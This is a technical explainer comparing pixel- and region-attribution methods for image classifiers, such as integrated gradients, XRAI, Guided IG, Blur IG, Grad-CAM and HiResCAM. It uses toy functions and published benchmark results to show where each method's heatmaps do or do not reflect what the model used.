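Both rules give the same order in the example, but they would differ with a fourth segment, D, that has an area of 20 and a total of 0.7, or 0.035 per pixel. The subtraction rule ranks C before D because 0.04 is more than 0.035. The union rule ranks D before C because adding D to A gives 5.7/120 = 0.0475, while adding C gives 7/150 = 0.0467. The union rule favours small additions at this stage because they lower the mask's high per-pixel average less.

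### The two-pixel test

Kapishnikov and colleagues moved from pixels to regions after testing an imaginary image with only two pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 255. The class score is 1 when both pixels are at 127 and a random number between 0 and 0.5 at the other points of a 20 by 20 grid, with a smooth surface connecting the points. Changing either pixel slightly from 127 makes the score drop sharply, so both pixels matter equally at the peak.

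The researchers generated many of these random surfaces. The gradient at the top of a peak is zero, so plain gradients gave both pixels an attribution of zero every time. Integrated gradients did better, but on some surfaces it gave one of the two pixels zero. The straight path from the baseline crosses random terrain before it reaches the peak, and the slopes along that path determine each pixel's attribution. Two networks could therefore respond identically to a photograph and its close variants but get different heatmaps because they respond differently to much darker copies.

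The two attributions always add up to the correct total, which is the score at the peak minus the score at the baseline, whatever lies between them. (The paper gives the total as 1, which is exact if the baseline scores 0.) Kapishnikov and colleagues took this as a reason to trust groups of pixels more than single ones. But completeness guarantees the sum only for an entire image, and the two pixels in this example make up the entire image.

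A region within a larger picture can lose its credit in the same way. Suppose a classifier needs both a dog's head and its body. As the picture fades in from black, the classifier detects the head at 20% brightness and the body at 60%. The score stays at 0 until 60%, then jumps to 1. The classifier has already detected the head by then, so only the change in the body affects the score. Integrated gradients, summed within each region, therefore gives the body 1 and the head 0, even though hiding the head would reduce the score to 0.

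Sundararajan and colleagues describe a smaller version of this. Suppose f is the lesser of x1 and x2, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives x1 the full attribution of 1, because x1 is the lesser value all along the path, while Shapley values give each input ½. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective. Someone who wants to know what would happen if x2 were removed has more reason to prefer Shapley values, because the output would drop to 0 even though integrated gradients gives x2 no attribution.

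Grouping pixels does reduce noise. When neighbouring pixels have positive and negative attributions, these mostly cancel in the sum. In a photograph of a balloon, Kapishnikov and colleagues found areas where individual pixels had strong scores but the total was nearly zero, and XRAI left those areas out. However, summing cannot restore credit that was assigned to a different region along the integration path.

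### From the total to the parts

Kapishnikov and colleagues justify XRAI mainly by deriving the importance of regions from completeness. Their example is a picture of a cat and a dog. Starting from an empty image, adding the cat raises the output for "cat" from about 0 to 1, and adding the dog then lowers it to 0.6. They argue that, by completeness, the cat's region must have a positive attribution and the dog's an attribution of −0.4. A background that does not affect the output should get roughly zero.

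The shares depend on which animal is added first. If the dog goes in first, the output for "cat" presumably stays near 0 until the cat raises it to 0.6, so the cat's share is about 0.6 and the dog's is about 0. Both divisions add up to 0.6, so both are complete. Integrated gradients uses neither order, since it fades in the whole picture at once, and completeness does not determine how it divides the 0.6. In the actual picture, the sums had the expected signs, positive in the box around the cat and negative in the box around the dog. This is encouraging, but it comes from one photograph and does not follow from completeness.

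*Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2021), which has the same first author as the XRAI paper, states that completeness determines the sum of the attributions but not the individual values. Sundararajan and colleagues had already shown that every smooth path from the baseline to the image produces complete attributions. They preferred the straight path because it is the only fixed path that always gives equal attributions to two inputs that play the same role and have the same values. This requirement is sensible, but a method can meet it and still fail to predict the effect of removing a region.

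For example, suppose the baseline for the test functions has all three regions faded out, so z1 = z2 = z3 = α along the straight path. For the both-needed function, z1·z2, the gradient for region 1 is z2, which equals α and averages ½. For the either-enough function, z1 + z2 − z1·z2, the gradient is 1 − z2, which equals 1 − α and also averages ½. Region 2 gets the same values by symmetry, and region 3 gets 0.

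| | Both-needed | Either-enough |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | (½, ½, 0) | (½, ½, 0) |
| Drop from hiding each region alone | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Score at α = 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.19 |

The attributions satisfy completeness in both columns, but none of the non-zero ones equals the drop in score from hiding its region. The last row shows that the path contains information that would distinguish the functions. The score rises early, while the picture is still faint, if one dog is enough, and late if head and body are both necessary. The integral adds early and late credit together, so the attributions don't show this difference.

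Dividing by area then introduces a ranking that does not come from the classifier. If regions 1 and 2 each have a total attribution of 0.5 but cover 100 and 400 pixels, their densities are 0.005 and 0.00125, and XRAI ranks the smaller region first. If two dogs are equally strong evidence for the class, the one farther from the camera ranks higher because it fills fewer pixels. Similarly, the smaller of the head and the body ranks higher, even though both are necessary for the classification.

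### Agreement with LIME

Garreau and Mardaoui found a link between integrated gradients and LIME. They started from their formula for linear classifiers, which multiplies each pixel's weight by the pixel's difference from the fill colour. A deep network has no fixed weights, so they replaced the weights with the average gradient along the straight path between the original image and one in which every superpixel has its fill colour. The result is integrated gradients summed over each superpixel, with LIME's filled image as the baseline.

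They then tested how well this approximates LIME on real networks, using 1,000 small images from CIFAR-10 and 1,000 larger photographs from an ImageNet competition. For each image, they listed the five superpixels with the largest positive values from each method, then divided the number of superpixels on both lists by the number on at least one.

| Network | Images | Overlap of the top five |
|---|---|---|
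| one layer | CIFAR-10 | 0.99 |
| 4 layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.81 |
| 8 layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.75 |
| 12 layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.71 |
| MobileNetV2 | ImageNet | 0.43 |
| DenseNet121 | ImageNet | 0.42 |
| InceptionV3 | ImageNet | 0.35 |

Two random lists would overlap by about 0.05 on the ImageNet photographs. An overlap of 0.35 means the lists typically share two or three of their five superpixels. The near-perfect agreement comes from a network that got only 35% of its test images right, so it is weak evidence about classifiers that people use.

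The overlap probably falls because the two methods alter the image in different ways. LIME removes about half of the superpixels and keeps the rest intact, while integrated gradients fades all of them by the same amount. This makes no difference for a linear classifier, but a deep network can respond differently to an image with holes than to one with low contrast. LIME's instability between runs may also explain some of the disagreement. Garreau and Mardaoui note that even when the two methods chose different superpixels, those superpixels often lay close together.

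Where the approximation holds, it saves a lot of time because it needs 20 gradient calculations instead of 1,000 classifier runs. It is useless for a model such as a random forest, whose output changes in steps. The gradient is zero almost everywhere, so every attribution is zero.

These results do not show that XRAI resembles LIME to the same degree. XRAI uses black and white baselines and overlapping segments, and ranks by density, whereas the comparison used sums. In the earlier example, ranking by sum puts B ahead of A and C, but XRAI puts most of B last.

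### Guided paths

The straight path also produces noise. *Guided Integrated Gradients* includes a photograph for which the score hardly changed over the last 70% of the path, although the gradients stayed large. Most of these gradients belonged to pixels with no overall effect on the score. Gradients at different points of the path tend to resemble each other, so the errors from these pixels accumulate over many steps instead of canceling out.

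Guided IG, the method the paper proposes, uses the classifier's gradients to choose the path. At each step, it finds the 10% of pixels with the smallest gradients among those that have not yet reached their final values, and moves only those towards the real image. Pixels to which the network is very sensitive therefore change last. The path still leads from the baseline to the image, so completeness holds. However, each step depends on the one before, so a computer cannot compute the steps for one image in parallel.

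The researchers tested Guided IG on closed loops, which run from a photograph through two random points and back. The average attribution over all loops is zero for every pixel, because each loop has a reverse that cancels it. On 10,000 random loops, Guided IG's mean squared error was about a quarter of the straight-line method's for Inception and about a fifth for the smaller MobileNet.

They also fed both kinds of pixel score into XRAI and compared the maps with objects that people had marked. The measure, AUC, is the chance that a random pixel inside the marked area ranks above a random pixel outside it. These are the results for Inception on 3,965 ImageNet photographs:

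| Pixel scores given to XRAI | Black baseline | Black and white | Two random baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| integrated gradients | 0.765 | 0.820 | 0.843 |
| Guided IG | 0.829 | 0.854 | 0.843 |

The improvement is largest, at 0.064, with a black baseline alone. It shrinks to 0.034 with the pair of baselines XRAI normally uses, and disappears with two random baselines. Choosing a better baseline therefore achieves much of what a better path does. Also, AUC measures localisation rather than faithfulness.

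For a network that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in photographs of the retina, Guided IG lowered XRAI's AUC with a black baseline from 0.793 to 0.630. Forcing the path to return to the straight line at 20 points, called anchors, raised the AUC to 0.831.

The both-needed function shows how a free path can go wrong. The head's gradient equals the current brightness of the body, and the body's gradient equals the current brightness of the head. If the head becomes slightly brighter than the body, its gradient is the smaller of the two, so Guided IG brings in the whole head before the rest of the body. The head then gets almost no credit and the body almost 1. With 20 anchors, the most uneven split possible is about 0.48 to 0.52. The researchers suggest 20 as a reasonable default.

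### Blurred paths

Blur IG, by Xu and colleagues, starts from an extremely blurred copy of the photograph instead of a black image and sharpens it step by step. At each step, it multiplies each pixel's gradient by the change in that pixel's value. The user no longer has to choose a baseline colour, but the initial blur must be strong enough to remove all information.

The path also shows at what level of detail the network recognises something. For a steel arch bridge, most of the attribution arose while the picture was still quite blurred, as the blur width fell from 6 to 3 pixels. For a Maltese dog, it arose as the width fell from 3 pixels to 0, presumably because telling one breed from another takes fine detail.

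In another of their photographs, the network correctly classified a container as "eggnog". Grad-CAM and ordinary integrated gradients marked the top of the container, while Blur IG marked the printed label. The researchers found that the network classified similar containers without a label as "water jug". This evidence supports the Blur IG map and is based on the network's classifications of other pictures rather than a person's idea of what should matter.

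Blurring hardly changes the middle of a large, evenly coloured patch until the blur is wide enough to reach the edges, so such a patch gets little attribution. LIME's average-colour fill has much the same weakness. Xu and colleagues report that Blur IG favours shape, while ordinary integrated gradients favours colours that contrast with the baseline. In a photograph of a baboon, integrated gradients highlighted the animal's pink face when the baseline was a grey version of the picture, and its lighter parts when the baseline was black. Blur IG highlighted the outline of the head and limbs.

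XRAI could use Blur IG for its pixel scores, but the researchers who suggested this did not test the combination. Google Cloud offers a related XRAI setting with a blurred baseline. It blends linearly from the blurred image to the sharp one, so the intermediate images are mixtures of the two, whereas in Blur IG they are versions of the photograph with progressively less blur.

Xu and colleagues see a problem with XRAI's segments that a better integration path does not solve. XRAI finds the segments without using the model, and they argue that this makes maps of ordinary photographs more coherent but less faithful. On 141 retina images, XRAI had an AUC of 0.805, compared with 0.818 for the same kind of pixel scores without segments and 0.831 for Blur IG. The differences are small, but the segments could plausibly explain them, because some signs of the disease are tiny dark spots, and XRAI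 discards segments under 20 pixels and widens the others.

Google Cloud's *Limitations of Vertex Explainable AI* similarly recommends XRAI for natural photographs with good contrast and several objects, and ordinary integrated gradients for X-rays. It also warns that XRAI works poorly on very tall or wide pictures, such as panoramas.

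## Class activation mapping and Grad-CAM

XRAI traces gradients back to the pixels and then groups the pixels into segments. Class activation mapping and its successor, Grad-CAM, instead score the cells of the feature maps in a convolutional layer near the end of the network, so they need no segmentation algorithm, fill or baseline image.

### Splitting a class score over the cells

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced class activation mapping (CAM) for networks that end very simply. After the last convolutional layer, such a network averages each feature map over all its cells, an operation called global average pooling. A single linear layer then turns these averages into logits:

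S_c = Σ_k w_k · (1/Z) Σ_ij A^k_ij

Here S_c is the logit of class c, A^k_ij is the activation of feature map k (also called channel k) in cell (i, j), Z is the number of cells, and w_k is the weight that connects channel k to class c. Swapping the order of the sums gives

S_c = (1/Z) Σ_ij M_ij, where M_ij = Σ_k w_k A^k_ij

M is the class activation map. It has one value for each cell, and the mean of those values is the logit. (Zhou and colleagues add up the activations instead of averaging them, so their map adds up to the logit.)

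For example, take a layer with two channels and a grid of 2 by 2 cells:

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 1 (weight 1) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Channel 2 (weight −1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Class activation map | 4 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0.5 |

The network's score is 1 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, which is also the mean of the map. The top left cell adds 1 to the score and the bottom right cell subtracts 0.5.

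The split is exact if the linear layer adds no constant to the logit, because a constant belongs to no cell. Zhou and colleagues set this constant to zero and found that this made little or no difference to accuracy. However, the split is exact only for cells, not for the corresponding patches of the photograph.

Each class has its own weights and therefore its own map. In a photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" marked the round upper part and the map for "palace" marked the flat part below it.

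Many networks of the time ended in several fully connected layers, so Zhou and colleagues had to replace those layers and retrain. The maps therefore explain the retrained network rather than the original. Retraining also made the networks less accurate. The share of images whose top prediction was wrong rose from 31.2% to 33.4% for VGG16. For AlexNet, an older and smaller network, it rose from 42.6% to 51.1%, and adding two convolutional layers lowered it to 44.9%.

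Zhou and colleagues also argue that averaging trains a network to respond to whole objects. Low activation in any cell lowers the average, so training rewards the network for responding to every part that helps identify the object. If the network kept only the maximum of each feature map, one strongly activated cell would be enough to produce a high value. Averaging did only slightly better in their localisation test, with errors on 56.4% of images against 57.8% for the maximum.

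### Grad-CAM's formula

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, made retraining unnecessary by using gradients in place of the linear layer's weights:

1. Run the classifier on the image and keep the feature maps of one convolutional layer, normally the last.
2. Back-propagate from the logit of the chosen class to that layer, which gives a gradient for every activation.
3. Average the gradients over each feature map to get one weight per channel.
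4. Multiply each feature map by its weight and add up the results cell by cell.
5. Replace negative values with zero (the ReLU operation).
6. Enlarge the map to the size of the image, blending smoothly between cells, and rescale its values for display.

As formulas, steps 3 to 5 are

α_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂S_c/∂A^k_ij

L_ij = max( 0, Σ_k α_k A^k_ij )

On a network with global average pooling and one linear layer, Grad-CAM reproduces the class activation map. Raising a single activation in channel k by 1 raises the channel's average by 1/Z and the logit by w_k/Z. The gradient is therefore w_k/Z in every cell, so its average is also w_k/Z. Before the ReLU, Grad-CAM's map is the class activation map divided by Z, and the rescaling removes the factor of 1/Z. In the example, the weights are ¼ and −¼, and the map is 1, 0, 0 and −½.

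Fully connected layers apply separate weights to each position, so in a network such as VGG16 the gradient varies from cell to cell. Averaging the gradient removes this variation, so the map is an approximation and its values no longer have to sum to any particular quantity.

Grad-CAM works with any output that has a gradient. Selvaraju and colleagues applied it to a network that answers questions about pictures and asked it what colour a fire hydrant was. The map for the answer "red" marked the red lower part, and the map for "yellow" marked the yellow cap.

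### What the ReLU and the rescaling hide

The ReLU turns the −½ in the bottom right corner into 0, so a reader of the finished heatmap can't tell this cell, which counted against the class, from the two cells that had no effect.

Selvaraju and colleagues use a ReLU to set negative values to zero because these probably belong to other classes in the picture. Without the ReLU, their localisation error rose from 59.65% to 74.98%. Some of that rise may come from rescaling the map. If software rescales the values 4, 0, 0 and −2 to run from 0 to 1, the two cells with no effect end up at ⅓. For the localisation test, the researchers drew a box around the largest connected area above 15% of the maximum, so such cells could fall inside the box.

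Selvaraju and colleagues recover the negative evidence by reversing the sign of the gradients and repeating the calculation. The resulting map marks the places that lower the score. In the example, it marks only the bottom right corner, where setting the activation to zero would raise the score from 0.5 to 1.

Rescaling each map to its own maximum also hides how strong the evidence is. Selvaraju and colleagues imperceptibly altered a photograph of a boxer dog and a tiger cat so that VGG16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "boxer" fell from 0.40 to about 10⁻²⁰, yet the Grad-CAM maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still marked the right animals. The researchers count this as robustness, and it does suggest that much of the evidence for both animals survived inside the network. But it also shows that a map can be clear and well placed even when the network gives the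 class almost no probability.

### Layers and resolution

For a 224-pixel image, VGG16's last convolutional layer has a grid of 14 by 14 cells, so the map contains 196 values, each covering a square 16 pixels wide. ResNet-50's last convolutional layer has only 7 by 7 cells, each 32 pixels wide. Enlarging the map to fit the image blends neighboring cells, which gives warm patches their smooth outlines. A single active cell in VGG16 produces a blob about 32 pixels wide, whatever the shape of the object or pattern that activated it.

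A 14 by 14 grid can separate a dog from a cat beside it, but usually not an eye from the rest of a small face. Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM maps as a starting point for outlining objects and found that thin bicycle frames went unmarked, probably because the grid was too coarse. Zhou and colleagues removed some layers from GoogLeNet, an early version of Inception, which refined its grid from 7 by 7 to 14 by 14. With five guesses allowed, the error in their localisation test fell from 49.3% to 43.0%. They had also added a new layer and retrained the network, so the finer grid may not account for all of the improvement.

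Earlier layers have finer grids, but Grad-CAM works worse on them. Selvaraju and colleagues found that VGG16's maps for "tiger cat" became steadily less accurate as they used layers closer to the input. In a 200-layer ResNet, neighbouring layers mostly gave similar maps, with larger changes where the network shrinks its grid. Channels in early layers respond to simple patterns such as edges, which occur on the cat, the dog and the sofa alike. Grad-CAM gives each channel a single weight, so it can't weight the cat's edges differently from the sofa's. Before applying Grad-CAM to a transformer, users must arrange the patch tokens into a grid.

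Selvaraju and colleagues add detail by multiplying the enlarged map by the pixel scores from guided backpropagation. The result, Guided Grad-CAM, shows the stripes of a tiger cat. But guided backpropagation gives nearly the same picture for "tiger cat" and "boxer", so the coarse map supplies nearly all the information about the class. The stripes would look much the same even if the network used them only to detect an animal.

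### Grad-CAM on the two test functions

Suppose the chosen layer has three cells, one for each region, and three channels. Channel 1 has the activation z1 in cell 1 and zero elsewhere. Likewise, channel 2 has z2 only in cell 2, and channel 3 has z3 only in cell 3. The later layers calculate the test function from these activations.

For the both-needed function, z1·z2, the gradient for channel 1 is z2 = 1 in cell 1 and 0 in the other two cells, so its average is ⅓. Channel 2 also gets ⅓ and channel 3 gets 0, so the map is (⅓, ⅓, 0), or (1, 1, 0) after rescaling. For the either-enough function, z1 + z2 − z1·z2, the gradients for channels 1 and 2 are 1 − z2 and 1 − z1, which both equal 0, so the map is (0, 0, 0).

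Apart from scale, these results match occlusion's, including the misleading blank map for two dogs. Unlike most real classifiers, both functions are linear in each variable taken separately, so an activation times its gradient equals the drop in output from setting that activation to zero.

Class activation mapping can't use the same layer, because one linear layer cannot multiply z1 by z2. In a network with global average pooling, an earlier layer would have to detect that the head and the body are both present, and it could record this in any cell that depends on both. If it used the head's cell, the map would credit only the head.

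### How well Grad-CAM agrees with occlusion

Selvaraju and colleagues compared the maps from several other methods with occlusion maps on 2,510 photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection with 20 kinds of object. The average rank correlation with the occlusion maps was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM, 0.208 for class activation mapping and 0.168 for guided backpropagation.

They concluded that Grad-CAM is more faithful than the earlier methods, which is fair if occlusion is the standard. But 0.254 is a weak correlation. If the scores follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution, Grad-CAM and occlusion agree about 59% of the time on which of two random patches matters more. Guessing would give 50%, and guided backpropagation about 56%. The paper's opening example, in which the two maps of a cat look very similar, is therefore not typical of how well the methods agree across all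 patches.

The figure may understate the agreement on the most important patches. Many patches in a photograph have little effect on the class, so their order is partly noise. The ReLU also sets many cells to exactly zero, which leaves them tied, while occlusion still ranks them. Occlusion is also an imperfect reference, because its results depend on the fill and it misses redundant evidence. Still, this result doesn't justify using a Grad-CAM map as a faster substitute for an occlusion map.

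### The doctor and nurse classifier

Even a coarse map can help find a fault in a classifier. Selvaraju and colleagues trained VGG16 to tell doctors from nurses, using an image search engine's 250 most relevant pictures for each word. The network did well on other pictures from the same search engine, but its accuracy on test images was only 82%.

The network mislabelled several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors, and its Grad-CAM maps marked people's faces and hairstyles. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The researchers added female doctors and male nurses, kept the number of pictures per class the same, and retrained the network. Accuracy rose to 90% on a more balanced test set, and the new maps marked white coats, stethoscopes and short sleeves.

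The maps alone did not identify the bias. A warm patch over a face could also mean that the network used age, expression or a surgical mask. The pattern of errors and the count of men and women made gender the likely explanation, and the improvement after rebalancing supported it. Comparing the accuracy for men and women would have revealed the same fault without a heatmap. The maps help most when nobody has thought of the right comparison yet, because they suggest where to look.

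### Variants that change the channel weights

*Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) reviews 57 methods descended from class activation mapping. They usually still compute a weighted sum of feature maps, and most differ in how they choose the weights, which layer they use or which output they explain.

**Grad-CAM++** aims to do better when an image contains several objects of the same class. It ignores negative gradients and gives each remaining one its own coefficient:

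α_k = Σ_ij a_ij · max(0, g_ij), where a_ij = 1 / (2 + T·g_ij)

Here g_ij is the gradient of the logit in cell (i, j) of channel k, and T is the channel's total activation.

In *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, Lerma and Lucas (2022) found that the Grad-CAM++ coefficients hardly vary. In VGG16, T·g_ij is usually small compared with 2, so a_ij is close to ½. Most coefficients for one photograph lay between 0.48 and 0.53, and results for 10,000 photographs were similar. Rescaling removes a constant factor, so Grad-CAM++ reduces to Grad-CAM with the negative gradients removed.

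They tested this by multiplying each photograph by its heatmap, which darkens the parts with low scores, and running the network on the result. On 4,219 photographs, the probability of the correct class was on average 1.24 times as high with Grad-CAM++ as with Grad-CAM. Removing the negative gradients gave a ratio of 1.16. With gradients of probabilities instead of logits, the two figures were 1.27 and 1.25. The two versions are therefore nearly equivalent for probabilities but less so for logits, where the ratio between them often differed by a factor of about 1.5 on single photographs.

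Lerma and Lucas also object to the derivation of the coefficients, because it has only one equation per class for about 100,000 unknowns in VGG16's last convolutional layer. They warn that the formula is unstable too, since the coefficient becomes very large when T·g_ij is near −2, and it exceeded a million on their photographs. The instability should rarely matter in practice. Activations after a ReLU are never negative, so T·g_ij can approach −2 only if the gradient is negative, and the method discards negative gradients.

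Removing negative gradients can inflate a cell's score. If both channels in the earlier example were active in the same cell, with activations of 4 and 2, class activation mapping would score the cell at 4 − 2 = 2. A method that uses only positive gradients would ignore the second channel and score the cell at 4. Lerma and Lucas found that some software offered as plain Grad-CAM drops negative gradients, so two programs labeled Grad-CAM can give different maps.

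**XGrad-CAM**, the method in *Axiom-based Grad-CAM* (2020), keeps negative gradients but weights each gradient by the activation in its cell:

α_k = Σ_ij (A^k_ij / T) · ∂S_c/∂A^k_ij

Suppose a channel has an activation of 4 in the top left cell and zero in the other three, with gradients of 0.2 in the top left and −0.2 elsewhere. Grad-CAM averages the gradients to get a weight of −0.1, so the top left cell gets −0.4, which the ReLU sets to zero. XGrad-CAM ignores the gradients in the empty cells, which only indicate how the class score would change if the pattern appeared there. Its weight is 0.2, so the top left cell gets 0.8.

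**Ablation-CAM** (Desai and Ramaswamy, 2020) sets one feature map at a time to zero and measures the change in the class score, without using gradients. *Axiom-based Grad-CAM* gives each channel's weight as the drop in score divided by the channel's total activation. The method is occlusion applied to channels instead of image patches. It leaves the image intact, but later layers may still receive combinations of activations that never occurred in training. It is also about 40 times slower, because the network must recalculate the score for every channel.

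*Axiom-based Grad-CAM* proves that XGrad-CAM and Ablation-CAM both reduce to class activation mapping, up to a constant, on a network with global average pooling and one linear layer. XGrad-CAM weights the gradient in each cell by activation, which changes nothing here because the gradient is the same in every cell of a channel. Ablation-CAM removes channel k, which lowers the logit by w_k·T/Z, where w_k is the channel's weight in the linear layer, T is its total activation and Z is the number of cells. It then divides by T, which leaves w_k/Z. ResNet-50 has this architecture, so someone explaining a logit from its last convolutional layer gains nothing by switching from class activation mapping to either method.

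**Score-CAM** (Wang et al., 2019) does give different weights on such a network. It enlarges each feature map to the size of the image, rescales its values to run from 0 to 1 and multiplies the image by it, so that only the areas where that channel is active remain visible. The channel's weight is the class score of this masked image minus that of a baseline image.

Wang and colleagues object that gradients vanish when a network is saturated, as in the either-enough function. Their second objection is an example in which three feature maps had Grad-CAM weights of 0.035, 0.027 and 0.021. The map with the highest weight covered an animal's head, but showing only the head raised the class score the least. The example shows that the gradient weight and the score increase measure different things, but it doesn't show that the gradient is wrong. In the both-needed function, the head alone scores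 0, although hiding it from the full picture removes the whole score.

The test functions make the difference plain, again with one channel for each region:

| Method | Both-needed | Either-enough |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, XGrad-CAM and Ablation-CAM, rescaled | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Score-CAM, weights as defined | (0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |
| Score-CAM, weights after a softmax | (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) | (0.42, 0.42, 0.16) |

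Score-CAM finds both dogs when one is enough for the classifier, but it misses the head and the body when the classifier needs both. The last row follows the algorithm in the paper, which applies a softmax over the channels to make the weights add up to 1. Every channel therefore gets a positive weight, and even the lawn gets a positive score.

Wang and colleagues compared the methods on 2,000 ImageNet photographs by keeping only the half of each picture that each method's map ranked highest. The class probability fell by 31.5% on average with Score-CAM, 45.5% with Grad-CAM++ and 47.8% with Grad-CAM. Areas that support the class on their own score well in this test, and Score-CAM's weights measure nearly the same thing, so the test is biased towards Score-CAM. Score-CAM also takes a lot of computation, because it runs the whole network once for each channel, and VGG16's last convolutional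 layer has 512 channels.

### Weights for each location and contrasts between classes

LayerCAM gives up the single weight per channel. As Eshghi and colleagues describe it, the method uses the positive gradient at each location, so the map is

L_ij = max( 0, Σ_k max(0, ∂S_c/∂A^k_ij) · A^k_ij )

LayerCAM multiplies gradients and activations cell by cell, so an edge detector can have a high weight on the cat and a low one on the sofa. This makes the finer grids of early layers usable, and LayerCAM combines their detail with maps from later layers, which are better at identifying the class. HiResCAM also multiplies cell by cell, but it keeps the negative gradients, which LayerCAM discards.

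Finer-CAM explains the logit of the chosen class minus the logit of a similar class, rather than the chosen class's logit alone. An ordinary map for one species of bird often marks the whole bird, because wings and feathers raise the logit of every species. In a network with one linear layer, Finer-CAM weights each channel by the difference between its weights for the two classes. If a "wings" channel has a weight of 2 for both species and a "red crest" channel has weights of 1 and 0, the differences are 0 and 1, so only the crest remains on the map.

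The same change works with Grad-CAM, LayerCAM and Score-CAM, and Eshghi and colleagues report that it improved localisation on collections of bird and car photographs. The user has to choose a comparison class that looks similar, because if the class were "airliner", a bird's wings and feathers would count as distinctive again.

Taking gradients of the probability p_c instead of the logit brings in a contrast automatically:

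∂p_c/∂A = p_c · ( ∂S_c/∂A − Σ_m p_m ∂S_m/∂A )

The sum runs over all classes m and weights each class by its probability. In Cai's photograph of a tiger cat and a boxer, the probability-based map for "tiger cat" left the dog out because the contrast was largely with the classes to which the network gave the highest probabilities. Finer-CAM's difference of logits also provides a contrast, but without the saturation that affects probabilities.

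## Whether a Grad-CAM heatmap marks places the model used

Reading a Grad-CAM heatmap as a map of the photograph requires two assumptions. The first is that the single weight Grad-CAM gives each channel is right at every location. This holds exactly for some common networks and fails for others. The second is that each cell of the feature map represents the patch of image at the same position. This is always an approximation, and it is least accurate for transformers.

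### One weight for every location

Suppose the last convolutional layer has a single feature map of 2 by 2 cells. The activation is 2 in the top left cell, 4 in the bottom right cell and 0 in the other two. The network flattens this map and passes it to one linear layer with a separate weight for each cell. The weights are 3 for the top left, −1 for the bottom right and 0 for the others. The class score is 3 × 2 − 1 × 4 = 2.

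The gradient in each cell equals the cell's weight. Grad-CAM averages the gradients 3, −1, 0 and 0 to get ½, then multiplies the whole feature map by ½.

| | Top left | Bottom right | Other two cells | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 2 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Gradient | 3 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Grad-CAM | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| HiResCAM | 6 | −4 | 0 | 2 |

Grad-CAM marks the bottom right cell most strongly, although that cell lowered the score. Setting its activation to zero would raise the score from 2 to 6. The ReLU at the end of Grad-CAM can't remove the error, because both values are positive.

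HiResCAM (high-resolution class activation mapping) multiplies each activation by the gradient in its own cell, without averaging. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, point out that Grad-CAM's single weight per channel can only keep the channel's pattern of activations or reverse its sign everywhere. HiResCAM therefore preserves a difference that Grad-CAM loses when later layers add a pattern's evidence in one place and subtract it in another. Its values of 6 and −4 add up to the score.

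### The HiResCAM proof and its limits

The proof covers any network in which a single linear layer follows the last convolutional layer. The class score is then

S_c = b_c + Σ_k Σ_ij w^k_ij · A^k_ij

where A^k_ij is the activation of channel k in cell (i, j), w^k_ij is the weight for that activation and b_c is a constant. The gradient of S_c for A^k_ij is w^k_ij, so HiResCAM's value for a cell is

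H_ij = Σ_k w^k_ij · A^k_ij

These are the terms the network adds up to get the score. They sum to S_c − b_c over all cells, so a cell has a positive value if and only if it raised the score. Grad-CAM replaces the separate weights w^k_ij with their average over the cells, so its values no longer match the terms in the sum.

If a network averages each feature map before the linear layer, as ResNets, DenseNets and GoogLeNet do, HiResCAM and Grad-CAM both reduce to class activation mapping. The first assumption is therefore exactly true when the heatmap explains a logit and is computed at the last convolutional layer of such a network, and switching to HiResCAM makes no difference.

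Neither method is guaranteed to mark only the locations the model used when the network has several fully connected layers, as VGG16 does, or when the method is applied at an earlier layer of any network. In these cases, the gradient describes only the effect of small changes in the activations. Draelos and Carin knew of no gradient-based method that was both reliably class-specific and guaranteed to mark only the locations used, for every network and layer. They recommend choosing a network that ends in one linear layer when an explanation has to be trustworthy.

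The guarantee does not cover the test functions, because a linear layer cannot multiply z1 by z2. Now suppose the three regions are three cells of one feature map, each with an activation of 1. For the both-needed function, z1·z2, the gradients are 1, 1 and 0, which average ⅔. For the either-enough function, z1 + z2 − z1·z2, all three gradients are 0.

| | Both-needed | Either-enough |
|---|---|---|
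| Grad-CAM, one channel for all regions | (⅔, ⅔, ⅔) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Grad-CAM, one channel for each region | (⅓, ⅓, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| HiResCAM, either arrangement | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

When the regions share a channel, Grad-CAM gives the lawn as much credit as the dog's head and body, while HiResCAM gives the lawn none, however the activations are divided among channels. HiResCAM's values match occlusion's, including the blank map when either of two dogs is enough. Its values add up to 0 in that case and 2 in the other, although both functions score 1.

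### How often the two maps differ

Draelos and Carin compared the methods on 1,449 photographs from PASCAL VOC 2012. They used versions of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without the averaging step, because with it Grad-CAM and HiResCAM would have produced identical maps. For each class, they measured the distance between a method's map and the locations the network used. HiResCAM's distance was always 0 because the proof defines the locations used as the HiResCAM map. Grad-CAM's average distance ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes. The experiment therefore measures how far Grad-CAM departs from HiResCAM in networks where the proof applies, and doesn't test the proof itself.

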